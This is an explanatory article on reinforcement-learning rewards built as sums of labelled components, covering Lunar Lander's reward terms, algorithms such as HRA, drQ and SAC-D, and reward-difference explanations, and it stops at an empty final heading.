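# Rewards built as sums of labelled components in reinforcement learning for control

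## What is a reward made of labelled components?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. In control tasks, where an agent steers a robot, a vehicle or a simulated spacecraft, designers usually want several things at once, such as progress, low fuel use and no crash. They write a term, or component, for each goal and add the terms together to get the reward. Each term has a human-readable label, so a person may be able to see how much of a decision traces to fuel and how much to the risk of crashing. This works only if each label accurately describes the number it is attached to, and often nobody has checked whether it does.

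### A lunar lander and its reward

Lunar Lander is a small simulation in which an agent must land a spacecraft on a pad. The state describes the situation at one moment. Gymnasium's documentation page, *Lunar Lander*, lists eight numbers for the state: two coordinates, two velocities, the angle, the angular velocity, and two flags for whether each leg touches the ground. An action is something the agent can do in a state. The agent has four actions here, which are to do nothing or to fire the main, left or right engine. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

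The lander's reward has components for landing, crashing, fuel and shaping. Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, the source code, gives +100 for coming to rest and −100 for a crash. Each frame of main engine at full power subtracts 0.30 points, and each frame of side engine subtracts 0.03. Designers add a shaping reward to guide learning toward the goal, not because what it rewards matters in itself. Without it, an untrained agent would crash many times before it received any hint of what a landing is. The lander's shaping uses a score that drops with distance from the pad, speed and tilt, and rises by 10 for each leg on the ground. The shaping reward at each step is the change in that score since the previous step, so a leg that touches down earns 10 points once and loses them if it bounces.

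Shaping can change which behaviour is best, which designers want to avoid. One kind that avoids this is "potential-based" shaping, roughly the discounted change in a score assigned to each state. It leaves the best policy unchanged, as van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) note in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, crediting a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues. The lander's shaping omits the discount and is absent on the final step, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it.

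In general notation, the composite reward R is a weighted sum of n component rewards:

R(s,a) = w_1 R_1(s,a) + ... + w_n R_n(s,a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and each weight w_i is a fixed number. If a component depends on the next state, as shaping does, R_i(s,a) stands for its average over the states that can follow. The reward is a linear sum of its components, but MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that each component may be any non-linear function of the state. The lander's distance score, for example, contains a square root. A constant factor can also be moved between a component and its weight without changing the reward, so the main-engine component can be written as −0.3 per frame with weight 1 or as −1 per frame with weight 0.3.

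Whoever splits the reward chooses how many components it has. MacGlashan and colleagues split the lander's reward into nine: landing, crash, main engine, side engines, left leg, right leg, angle, position and velocity. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues combine the two legs into one component, for a total of eight. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander-Continuous*, a version of the simulation that returns its reward in parts, has four, with landing and crashing in the same component. On the last step, the simulation's code overwrites the reward with +100 or −100, which discards that step's fuel and shaping terms. Anyone who splits the reward has to set those terms to zero on that step, or the components will not add up to the reward the agent received.

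### The sum over time and the sum over components

The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. An agent that maximised only the next reward would never burn fuel to land. With γ = 0.99, the setting in both lander studies above, a +100 landing bonus 100 steps away adds about 37 points to the current return.

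Readers new to the subject tend to confuse two sums: the return, which adds rewards over time steps, and the composite reward, which adds weighted components within a step. The table shows both for the last three steps of an invented landing, with all weights equal to 1.

| Step | Landing | Crash | Fuel | Shaping | Composite reward | Discount | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
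| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | +4 | 3.7 | 1 | 3.70 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 2 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| 2 | +100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.9801 | 98.01 |
| Discounted total | 98.01 | 0 | −0.3 | 5.98 | | | 103.69 |

The total is 103.69 whether the rows or the columns are added first. The standard simulator returns only the composite column. Understanding why the agent fired its engine at step 0 requires the bottom row, which shows a fuel penalty of 0.3 points compared with 98 points for landing.

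Researchers also split tasks into successive stages, such as "reach the pad" and then "touch down", which is common in hierarchical reinforcement learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues call their split by type of reward "orthogonal and complementary" to that one, so a designer can use either or both.

### Why component values add up

The table follows one flight, but an agent's actions and the environment generally both involve chance, so we average over the possible outcomes. The Q-value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. The component value Q_i^π(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of component i's reward, R_i, under the same conditions.

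For any fixed policy π, the Q-value is the weighted sum of the component values. In the proof, E is the expectation over trajectories that start with state s and action a and then follow π, Σ_t is the sum over time steps, and Σ_i is the sum over components.

1. Q^π(s,a) = E( Σ_t γ^t Σ_i w_i R_i(s_t,a_t) ), which is the definition with the composite reward written out.
2. = E( Σ_i w_i Σ_t γ^t R_i(s_t,a_t) ), because one may add the columns before the rows. (With bounded rewards and γ below 1 the sums converge, so the swap is legitimate.)
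3. = Σ_i w_i Q_i^π(s,a), because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

That last step, linearity of expectation, does not require the components to be independent. The identity holds exactly even when fuel use and crashing depend on each other. Linearity also lets a designer change the weights and re-score the current policy without further learning, as MacGlashan and colleagues observe. They caution that the new scores describe the old policy, and an agent retrained under the new weights may behave quite differently.

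The proof requires every component value to refer to the same policy. If each component is instead valued under the policy that is best for it alone, the sum can be higher than any single policy can achieve. For fuel alone, the best policy never fires an engine and scores 0. For landing alone, the best policy lands and scores 100. These add up to 100, but a comment in the source code puts the fuel penalty of a simple hand-written landing routine at about 30 points, so such a landing scores about 70 (leaving aside shaping and the discount). The hybrid reward architecture of van Seijen and colleagues, in its basic form, adds up component values that each assume their own best policy.

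### Reward heads, value heads and faithful labels

In practice, a neural network estimates these quantities. Its early layers, called the shared trunk, process the state, and several outputs, called heads, read from them. A reward head predicts one component's reward at the present step, while a value head predicts the discounted future sum of that component. Two heads labelled "crash" can therefore give very different numbers. For example, when a lander is in free fall fifty steps above the ground, its crash reward at this step is 0. If the policy never fires the engine, its crash value is about −60, which is the penalty of 100 discounted over fifty steps. If the policy reliably brakes in time, the crash value in the same state is close to 0.

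A reward head's label is faithful if the head's output changes when what the label names changes, and only then. The output can be in any unit, because the component's weight can absorb a change of unit. Dependence on information that the label does not cover is called leakage.

The same definition applies differently to a value head. Speed, height and tilt should all affect the crash value, because they all affect whether the lander crashes later. The head should be judged by the standard in *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011), which calls an approximate value function accurate to the extent that its numbers match those of the true value function. A value head's label is therefore faithful when the underlying component reward fits the label and the head's output matches Q_i^π for the policy in use.

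The second condition can fail while the first holds. MacGlashan and colleagues found that value predictions for the lander's crash component drifted above zero, although a sum of penalties can never be positive. They also found that predictions for the landing component stayed flat after touchdown, while the true value was still rising towards the bonus. The simulator gives that bonus many steps after touchdown, and the eight state numbers do not change in between, so the network's input did not indicate how close the bonus was.

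### Four situations

How one would establish faithfulness, and what it would even mean, depends on what the learner gets to see.

In the simplest situation, people write the components by hand and the learner observes each of them at every step. A formula supplies the component rewards, so no reward head is needed and only the value heads have to learn. The labels can still mislead, because a component's formula may not match what a reader takes its label to mean. The lander's "crash" component gives −100 when the craft hits the ground, but also when it drifts out of the side of the picture. Its "landing" component gives +100 when the craft comes to rest, "whether or not it is on the landing pad", in Gymnasium's wording. A head that predicts these two components perfectly is therefore predicting "crashed or left the view" and "came to rest somewhere", which differ slightly from "crash" and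 "landing". Here a reader can find out what each component means by reading the code, which isn't possible in the other situations.

Sometimes the components exist but the learner observes only their sum. *RD2 Reward Decomposition with Representation Decomposition* addresses tasks where the designers know that several reward channels exist but have access only to the full reward. Anyone who uses the standard lander is in the same position, because the code computes the components internally and returns only their sum. A faithful fuel head would reproduce the fuel component that the code computed at each step, but a good fit to the total is weak evidence that it does, since infinitely many sets of components have the same sum.

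A third possibility is that people judge each component separately. An observer watches two flights and says which used less fuel, then which touched down more gently. A reward head for "gentle" learns from the answers about gentleness. No formula exists to check the head against, so the standard has to be what people mean by "gentle" when they attend to that aspect alone. But observers may mark a flight as gentle because they liked it overall, and the head may learn something that merely accompanies gentleness in the training flights, such as a slow descent.

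Sometimes people judge only whole behaviours, saying that one flight was better than another without giving a reason. Whoever builds the model then chooses how many heads it has and what to call them. Of the ways to build such a reward, this one gives the least support for a label being faithful. A label is faithful only if a sum can express the person's preferences, which is not guaranteed, those preferences include something the label names, and the head tracks it. Judgements of whole flights are evidence about the total, so evidence for any single label has to come from elsewhere, for instance from changing one factor of a state and checking which heads' outputs change.

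### Where the idea comes from

The early work had little to do with explanation. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent out of subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process, and a central arbitrator that picked the action with the highest summed Q-value. They noted that the sum is right when the subagents learn the value of the policy the whole agent follows, but goes wrong when each learns the value of the policy that is best for its own reward. In the Horde architecture, Sutton and colleagues ran many small learners, called "demons", in parallel on a mobile robot. Each demon had its own policy, reward and termination rule, so their values were separate predictions about the world and did not add up to one task reward. In 2017, van Seijen and colleagues split a single game reward among several heads on a shared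 network to learn faster. The use for explanation came soon after. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018), Erwig, Fern and colleagues had programmers mark meaningful reward types in a program's code, and used those types to explain the program's learned decisions. In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues, a group with some of the same members, applied the idea to the lunar lander and compared actions by their component values. In the same year, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reported a 124-participant study that showed non-experts charts of predicted reward types. MacGlashan and colleagues later used the method to help engineers find out why training has gone wrong.

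## How does an agent learn a separate value for each component?

A component value adds up rewards over the whole future, and an agent cannot wait for the future to end before it learns. It learns from single steps instead. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives the component rewards r_1, ..., r_n and arrives in state s'. The value of component i at (s,a) should equal the reward that just came in plus the discounted value of what follows. The learner therefore moves its estimate toward this target:

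r_i + γ Q_i(s',a')

Here a' is an action in the next state. If the learner keeps a table with one number for each state and action, the update is

Q_i(s,a) ← (1−α) Q_i(s,a) + α [r_i + γ Q_i(s',a')]

where the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the move. Take a fuel head whose current estimate is −4. The reward is −0.3 and the estimate at the next step is −3, so with γ = 0.99 the target is −0.3 − 2.97 = −3.27. With α = 0.1 the estimate moves from −4 to about −3.93. If s' ends the episode, nothing follows and the target is r_i alone.

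The environment supplies r_i and s', and the designer sets γ and α. The remaining term, the next action a', determines which policy's future rewards the head predicts. Juozapaitis and colleagues write three algorithms as one piece of pseudo-code in which only the line for a' changes.

| Algorithm | a' in the target of head i | What head i learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| HRA (hybrid reward architecture) | The action with the highest Q_i, chosen separately for each head | Component i under the policy that is best for component i alone |
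| drSARSA | The action the agent takes next | Component i under the policy the agent follows while training |
| drQ | The action with the highest weighted sum of all heads | Component i under the policy that is best for the sum |

The prefix "dr" stands for "decomposed reward". drSARSA is Russell and Zimdars's method with reward types in place of subagents, and drQ adapts an algorithm for teams of cooperating agents that Kok and Vlassis published in 2004.

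### Why HRA's heads describe policies the agent never follows

In HRA, each head's target uses the next action that is best for that head's own component. Q-learning, the standard algorithm for a single reward, also uses the best next action, but with a single reward there is only one best policy. With several heads, each target is based on a different policy, and the agent follows none of them because it chooses actions by the sum of the heads' values.

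As in the earlier fuel and landing example, the values from such heads can add up to more than any single policy can score. With non-negative weights, the values from fully trained heads never add up to less than the true optimal value. HRA's overestimate can change the agent's behaviour because it is larger for some actions than for others.

A simplified version of Cliffworld, a small grid used by Juozapaitis and colleagues, shows how badly this can go. The agent stands in a cell with a prize of 15 directly above it and a wall to its right. A prize of 10 is six moves away. Either prize ends the episode, γ is 0.99, and each prize has its own head. If the agent goes up, it collects 15 and the episode ends, so the head for the other prize contributes 0. If it bumps into the wall, it stays in place and loses a step. The first head's value for that move is 0.99·15 = 14.85, which assumes the agent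 goes up next. The second head's value is 0.99^6·10 = 9.41, which assumes the agent walks to the other prize instead. The sum is 24.26, which no policy can achieve because reaching either prize ends the episode.

| Action | HRA: 15-head | HRA: 10-head | HRA: sum | drQ: 15-head | drQ: 10-head | drQ: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go up | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Bump the wall | 14.85 | 9.41 | 24.26 | 14.85 | 0 | 14.85 |
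| Step toward the 10 | 14.70 | 9.51 | 24.21 | 14.70 | 0 | 14.70 |

Under HRA, bumping scores highest. Bumping leaves the agent in the same cell with the same values, so it bumps forever and collects nothing. More training would not help, because HRA's heads converge to these values. Under drQ, both heads estimate the value of the policy that goes up. That policy never reaches the prize of 10, so the second head's value falls to 0 and going up scores highest.

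### HRA on fruit collection and Ms. Pac-Man

van Seijen and colleagues knew that HRA's target generally differs from the optimal one. They wanted faster learning, and they accepted a good policy in place of the best one. Their reasoning was that a head for one small part of the reward depends on only a few features of the state, which makes its value easier to learn than the value of the whole.

They also tried a fourth target, which averages Q_i(s',a') over all actions, as if the agent moved at random from the next step on. All heads then estimate values for the same random policy, so their sum is exactly the value of that policy. The agent still takes the action with the highest sum, so the heads don't describe what it does. In the two-prize cell the agent goes up, because no single policy can collect more than 15 from there and every detour reduces the discounted reward.

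Van Seijen and colleagues first tested HRA on a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations, five of which hold a fruit in any episode. Each fruit gives +1, and the episode ends when the agent has eaten all five or after 300 steps. They built one network with 110 binary inputs, a hidden layer of 250 units and ten heads, one per location, and trained it in two ways. DQN (deep Q-network), a standard method for a single reward, trained the network on the sum of the heads, while HRA trained each head on its own fruit. HRA learned clearly better, and its best results came with the random-policy target. When each head received only the agent's position and its own fruit as input, HRA improved further and DQN got worse. The benefit therefore seems to come from training the heads separately, since the shape of the network alone did not help DQN.

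The second test was the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. The table compares HRA with people, the best earlier learning methods and A3C, another standard single-reward method. Fixed-start games always begin the same way, while random-start games begin at points taken from a human player's game.

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
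| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier learning method | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with similar preprocessed inputs | 2,423 | 589 |

HRA reached these scores after about 150 million frames, while A3C trained for 800 million. Preprocessing cannot explain the gap, because A3C did about as badly when it learned from raw pixels.

It is less clear how much the basic HRA rule contributed. The Ms. Pac-Man agent learned close to 1,800 small value functions, each for reaching one place in the maze under random movement, so its heads did not use their own best actions. It multiplied each value by a weight for the object at that place, such as 10 for a pellet and −1,000 for a ghost. Two extra heads encouraged exploration. With a plain sum of heads, scores climbed to about 10,000 and then fell, because the ghost values outweighed the pellet values once few pellets remained.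 Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the combined point-scoring heads to lie between 0 and 1 and cutting the ghost weight to −10. A later version reached the game's maximum of 999,990 points, but by replaying memorised action sequences in a game that always starts identically. These experiments are good evidence that splitting a reward can speed up learning, but they did not test whether a head's value matches what the agent will go on to do.

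### Checking heads against exact values

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested how accurately the heads learn the component values in Cliffworld, a grid small enough to solve exactly. It has cliffs worth −10, gold worth 10, two treasures worth 1 and 15, and a monster, and each kind of object has its own component. At each stage of training, they used the rules of the grid to compute the true component values of the agent's current greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest sum. They then averaged the absolute difference between those values and the heads' outputs.

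The experiments used neural-network versions of all three algorithms. The version of drQ, called drDQN, works like DQN. It stores past steps in a memory, trains on random samples from it, and computes targets with an older copy of the network so that they don't shift at every update. For each sampled step, drDQN sums the outputs of the older copy's heads, finds the action a⁺ with the highest sum in s', and trains each head i toward r_i + γ Q_i(s',a⁺). The heads can share a trunk, but in Cliffworld each component had its own linear network.

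Averaged over five runs, drDQN and the neural version of drSARSA ended with almost no deviation from the exact values, and both found the optimal policy. HRA's deviation stayed large and its policy failed. In the cell directly below the treasure worth 15, the HRA agent kept moving right, into the wall, until the episode ended. Its treasure head's predictions were close to those of the other algorithms, but its gold head predicted extra gold for each of the three actions that did not end the episode. Gold ends the episode in the two-prize example but not in the full grid. The error has the same source in both, because the treasure and gold heads' predictions were based on different future actions.

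Lunar Lander gave a similar but worse result. drDQN and drSARSA learned to land consistently, while HRA's policy kept getting worse, and the lander either rose out of the picture or toppled over and crashed. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared the component values of doing nothing and firing the main engine, and found that HRA favoured doing nothing because it avoided penalties for fuel, speed and tilt. They blame the separate optimisation of each component. This probably causes the failure because the crash head's value is calculated as if the agent will fire whatever engines it needs from the next step on, while the fuel head's value is calculated as if it will never fire them again. At every step, delaying the burn then appears to lose almost no reward, so the agent keeps delaying until it is too late to prevent a crash.

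drSARSA has a subtler fault. During training the agent occasionally takes a random action in order to explore, and drSARSA's heads include the cost of those random actions. After training, designers usually switch exploration off, so the heads describe a slightly clumsier agent than the one in use. Reducing exploration during training would not solve this, as Juozapaitis and colleagues point out, because the learner needs to try inferior actions to value them accurately, and an explanation often compares the chosen action with an inferior one. The size of this fault depends on the task. In Cliffworld it was small, even though the agent still explored at a rate of 10% at the end of training. In a task where one random action can be fatal, such as walking along a cliff edge, one would expect it to be larger.

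### When drQ converges

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that when drQ stores its values in a table, each head converges, with probability 1, to the value of its component under the optimal policy for the composite reward. As in standard Q-learning, the learner must update every state-action pair infinitely often, and the learning rates must satisfy Σ α_t = ∞ and Σ α_t² < ∞. The first condition ensures that the learner can correct any initial error, and the second ensures that random noise eventually averages out.

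Half of this follows from older results. Adding up the targets of all heads, with weights of 1, gives

Σ_i [r_i + γ Q_i(s',a⁺)] = r + γ max_a Q(s',a)

where r is the composite reward and Q is the sum of the heads. This is the ordinary Q-learning target, so the sum converges to the optimal value for the usual reasons.

Convergence is harder to prove for the individual heads. The usual proof requires each update to be a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance to the right answer by a fixed factor on average. A single drQ head lacks this property early in training because its target depends on a⁺, which depends on all the other heads. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the update becomes a contraction after a finite number of updates, and that its fixed point is the correct set of component values. Roughly, once the sum is accurate enough, the greedy action stops changing, and each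 head then evaluates a fixed policy.

When the best choices are exactly tied in total value, the component values depend on how the agent breaks the tie. Suppose two prizes of 15 are equally far away and belong to different components. Going to either one is optimal and gives a total of 15, but the component values are (15, 0) for one route and (0, 15) for the other.

The theorem covers tables only. For drDQN, which uses a neural network, the support is experimental.

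*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces MD3QN, which uses the same a' as drQ but learns the joint probability distribution of the component returns, where the other methods learn only averages. Different joint distributions can have the same averages. For example, a policy that collects a prize of 15 and a prize of 10 together half the time, and nothing otherwise, has average component returns of 7.5 and 5 (ignoring the discount). A policy that always collects exactly one of the two, each with equal chance, has the same averages. In a maze where taking one prize rules out the other, MD3QN's predictions matched the true either-or pattern. Zhang and colleagues proved that the joint distribution converges when the policy is fixed, but while the policy is still improving, their proof covers only the expected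 total.

On six Atari games with rewards split by source, MD3QN matched or beat HRA. The two methods differ both in how they choose a', the next action used in the update target, and in whether they learn distributions, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered. On several of the games, MD3QN did no better than MMDQN, a distributional method that learns only the total return, so splitting the reward does not reliably raise the score.

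### Continuous actions

The lander above has four actions, so an algorithm can compare all of them. A walking robot sets a continuous torque at every joint, so no algorithm can list every possible action. Actor-critic methods therefore train two networks. The critic estimates the Q-value of an action, and the actor learns to propose actions with high estimated Q-values.

This setup mostly settles the choice of a'. There is one actor, so the natural a' is its proposal in the next state, and every head of the critic uses it. MacGlashan and colleagues give a three-step recipe for splitting the reward in such a method:

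1. Give the critic one output per component.
2. Train each output with the method's usual update, using that component's reward.
3. Add up the outputs, with their weights, whenever the method improves the actor.

They applied the recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method that also rewards the actor for keeping its actions somewhat random. This bonus is proportional to the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness, and it stops the policy from settling too early on one behaviour. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates, because an actor that searches for high ratings tends to find the critic's overestimates. The decomposed version, SAC-D, performs each update as follows:

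1. It draws a stored step (s, a, s') with its m component rewards, and samples an action a' from the current actor in s'.
2. It adds the entropy bonus as component m+1, with reward −γ α log π(a'|s'), where α now sets the size of the bonus. (MacGlashan and colleagues print this term without the minus sign, but the SAC target they start from requires it.)
3. It adds up the heads of each critic's target copy at (s',a') and picks the critic with the lower total.
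4. It takes every component's next-step value from that one critic and trains head i of both critics toward r_i + γ Q_i(s',a').
5. It updates the actor on the weighted sum of the heads, again using the critic with the lower total.

Giving entropy its own head keeps the bonus for randomness out of the heads for fuel or progress, and the heads still add up to the value that SAC optimises.

The third step replaced a simpler version that worked badly, in which each head took the lower of its two estimates. Suppose one critic predicts 80 for landing and −20 for crashing, a total of 60, while the other predicts 70 and −5, a total of 65. Taking the lower estimate for each head gives 70 and −20, a total of 50, which is more pessimistic than either critic. SAC-D instead compares the totals and uses the first critic's 80 and −20, because the actor exploits errors in the total.

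The shared trunk causes a second problem. A change that improves the fuel predictions can make the crash predictions worse, and a component with very large errors can dominate every update. MacGlashan and colleagues addressed this with conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which reweights the components' gradients at every step to maximize the improvement of whichever component improves least. In their runs, CAGrad gave less weight to the components with the largest losses.

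MacGlashan and colleagues compared these variants with SAC on eight simulated tasks: Lunar Lander with continuous controls, two versions of a two-legged walker, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. All variants used previously published SAC settings, with ten training runs per task. The simple version did significantly worse than SAC overall. SAC-D with CAGrad did slightly better than SAC, although its scores varied more. It did much better than SAC on the harder version of the two-legged walker, which has to cross obstacles, but they make no strong claim about why.

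Without CAGrad, SAC-D performed close to SAC on most tasks but failed badly on Ant. Ant episodes rarely end early, so the memory holds few examples of endings. When an episode does end early, every component's future value drops to zero at once, which produces very large errors in the heads. In ordinary SAC, some of these errors may cancel because the lost progress reward and the saved control cost have opposite signs. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this explanation by removing early endings from Ant, which considerably narrowed the gap between SAC and SAC-D.

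Adding CAGrad slows training considerably. On the harder walker, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran only 26. Designers can therefore learn component values with little loss of performance, but doing so sometimes takes much more computing time. However, the benchmark measured total reward, and a high total does not guarantee that each head is accurate.

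### Changing the weights during training

A designer can also change the weights while the agent is learning. MacGlashan and colleagues did this on the harder walker, where agents early in training tended to stand still because they were more likely to fall than to make progress. The researchers raised the weight of the falling penalty from 0.01 to 1 during training, and the agents made more forward progress early on.

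Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, automated the idea for a two-legged robot with ten joints. Its reward has six components: completed gait cycles, forward steps, motor torque, pelvis height, pelvis orientation and falling. They used DDPG, an actor-critic method whose actor outputs a single definite action, and gave its critic six heads that share all but the last layer. All heads use the actor's next action as a'. Every 20 episodes the method recomputes a weight m_k for each of the K components:

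m_k = K(μ_k + exp(σ_k²)) / Σ_j (μ_j + exp(σ_j²))

Here μ_k is the component's recent average reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and σ_k² measures its spread. Components with a high average reward get more weight, on the theory that the robot should learn easy skills such as balance first. Components whose reward varies more also get more weight. Two components with averages of 0.8 and 0.2 and no spread get weights of 1.2 and 0.8, and no component can get more than about twice the weight of another. While these weights apply, the actor maximises a somewhat different sum from the one the designer wrote.

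Total reward began to rise after about 2,000 episodes with the full method, which combines the heads with changing weights, after 4,000 with the heads alone, and after 6,000 with plain DDPG. Huang and colleagues then pushed the simulated robot in 100 trials per condition. Under a sideways push of 8 newtons, the robot recovered in over 90% of trials with the full method and about 80% with each of the other two. With obstacles 1.2 cm high, it succeeded more than 60% of the time with the full method and about 50% with the others. On slopes, the heads alone did about as well as plain DDPG, while the full method was nearly 20 percentage points ahead at 12 degrees, so the gain there came from the changing weights rather than the separate values. The policy also worked on a physical robot, which recovered from a push.

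Results on standard simulated tasks are more mixed. On Walker2d, DDPG averaged 2,399 over ten runs and the full method averaged 3,218, but both standard deviations were above 1,100. Adding the heads and the changing weights to PPO, another standard method, produced a clearer gain. The Walker2d score rose from 3,589 to 4,688, and the standard deviation fell from 757 to 220.

A fixed weighting rule may not suit every robot. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to choose among several rules. The method, AHRS, builds on PPO and gives each component its own value head. Before training, GPT-4o receives the 2021 rule as an example and writes a set of alternatives, including one that gives more weight to unstable components and another that gives them less. Every 100 rounds of training, GPT-4o receives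 each component's recent average returns and picks the rule used to calculate the weights. It also writes one additional reward component for each task.

The table shows total reward on six simulated tasks. "PPO with fixed rule" uses separate heads and the 2021 formula. "Scheduling only" is AHRS without the additional component.

| Task | PPO | PPO with fixed rule | Scheduling only | Full AHRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
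| AnymalTerrain (four-legged robot) | 22.26 | 23.25 | 23.47 | 23.64 |
| Ant | 9,503 | 8,852 | 9,562 | 10,118 |
| ShadowHand (robot hand) | 7,000 | 7,350 | 7,448 | 7,642 |
| Quadcopter | 1,268 | 1,291 | 1,297 | 1,344 |
| AllegroHand (robot hand) | 4,502 | 4,409 | 4,582 | 4,647 |
| Cassie (two-legged robot) | 1.55 | 1.61 | 1.69 | 1.67 |

Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 6.48% over PPO, but that figure includes the additional component. Scheduling alone gains about 4.3% on average, according to the table, and its 0.6% gain on Ant is well within the variation between runs. The fixed rule did worse than plain PPO on Ant and AllegroHand, which supports the worry that one rule does not suit every robot.

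Two further comparisons suggest that the language model's choices matter. Picking a rule at random and asking the language model for the weights directly both gave lower rewards than AHRS on all six tasks. However, PPO's value heads are less useful than SAC-D's for explaining single decisions. They estimate how much of each component will follow from a state, not from each action in that state, so they cannot directly show what the robot would have gained or lost by acting differently.

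## What do component values tell people about an agent's choices?

An agent's Q-values show which action it prefers, but they give no reason for the preference. Component values can supply reasons, because they show what the agent expects to gain and give up with each action. Juozapaitis and colleagues obtain these reasons by subtraction. To compare action a_1 with action a_2 in state s, they compute one difference per component:

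Δ_i = w_i [Q_i(s,a_1) − Q_i(s,a_2)]

They use weights of 1 and call the list of differences a reward difference explanation (RDX), which they draw as a bar chart. A positive bar is a reason to choose a_1, and a negative bar is a reason against it. The bars add up to the difference between the two total Q-values, so if the agent prefers a_1, the positive bars outweigh the negative ones.

Subtracting one action's component values from another's removes the reward that the agent expects from both. If the lander expects 90 points for landing whether or not it fires an engine now, those points are not a reason to fire it.

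Here is an invented case. A lander is falling towards the pad, and the table compares firing the main engine with doing nothing.

| Component | Difference | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | +6 | Braking makes a crash less likely |
| Velocity | +3 | Braking earns shaping reward for slowing down |
| Landing | +1 | Braking makes a landing slightly more likely |
| Position | −6.5 | Braking delays the shaping reward for nearing the pad |
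| Main engine | −0.5 | Braking burns fuel |

The total is +3, so the agent fires the engine. Five bars are easy to read, but a reward with a dozen components can overwhelm a reader. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which keeps only the reasons that settle the choice. It has a positive part, MSX⁺, and a negative part, MSX⁻:

1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. This is the disadvantage, here 6.5 + 0.5 = 7.
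2. Find the smallest set of positive differences whose sum exceeds the disadvantage. The 6 is not enough alone, and 6 + 1 only ties, but 6 + 3 = 9 exceeds 7. MSX⁺ is therefore {6, 3}, or crash and velocity.
3. Add up MSX⁺ without its smallest member. This is the just-insufficient advantage, here 6.
4. Find the smallest set of negative differences whose total size exceeds the just-insufficient advantage. The 6.5 does so alone, so MSX⁻ is {6.5}, or position.

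The agent brakes because a lower crash risk and the reward for slowing down together outweigh the delay in reaching the pad. MSX⁻ shows that the explanation needs both reasons, because neither alone outweighs the 6.5 points for position.

A program can find MSX⁺ quickly by adding the positive differences, largest first, until their sum exceeds the total disadvantage. If a_1 is better on every component, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both MSX⁺ and MSX⁻ empty. If the choice depends on every component, the MSX is as long as the RDX.

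These explanations can be no more accurate than the component values they use. Each of HRA's heads estimates value under a different future policy, so the values can include gains that the agent will never collect. The values also depend on how the designer split the reward, since moving reward between components can change every component's value without changing the agent's behavior.

### How strongly a component steers a continuous action

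A reward difference explanation (RDX) compares two actions. A robot that sets continuous torques has infinitely many alternatives to the action it chose, and none is the obvious one to compare. MacGlashan and colleagues instead ask how the action would change if one component were missing, and they call this change the component's influence.

Ideally, one would train an agent on the full reward and another on the reward without component i, then measure the distance between their actions in state s. That takes an extra training run for every component. MacGlashan and colleagues avoid the extra runs by keeping the current policy's component values and leaving component i out of the sum. Finding the best action under the reduced sum would still be slow, so they compare only the direction in which each sum pushes the current action:

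I_i(s) = λ ‖∇_a Q(s,ā) − ∇_a Q_¬i(s,ā)‖

Here ā is the action the policy proposes, λ is a step size, and Q_¬i is the weighted sum without component i. The gradient ∇_a points in the direction where a small change in action raises the value fastest, and its length is how steeply the value rises. These gradients train the actor, so influence measures how much the actor's next update would change without component i.

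All the other components cancel in the subtraction, which leaves I_i(s) = λ ‖w_i ∇_a Q_i(s,ā)‖. Influence therefore depends on how steeply the component's weighted value changes with the action, not on how large that value is. Dividing each influence by the sum of all influences gives fractional influence, which makes components comparable.

The next table, also invented, shows a lander with a continuous throttle.

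| Component | Value at the current throttle | Change per unit of extra throttle | Fractional influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 80 | +1 | 10% |
| Velocity | −6 | +4 | 40% |
| Fuel | −3 | −5 | 50% |

Landing has by far the largest value but the least influence, because its value stays close to 80 points at any throttle setting. The three components' slopes cancel, so the actor leaves the throttle where it is. Removing the fuel component would leave a slope of +5, and the actor would open the throttle. Removing the landing component instead would leave a slope of −1, and the actor would close the throttle slightly.

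Because of how it is calculated, influence does not show whether a component pushes the throttle up or down. It also measures the slope only at the current action. If the crash value is flat around a safe action but drops steeply a little further away, the crash penalty gets almost no influence, even though it rules out the dangerous actions nearby. Because the component values describe only the current policy, influence also cannot show what an agent trained without the component would do.

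### What engineers found in the lander

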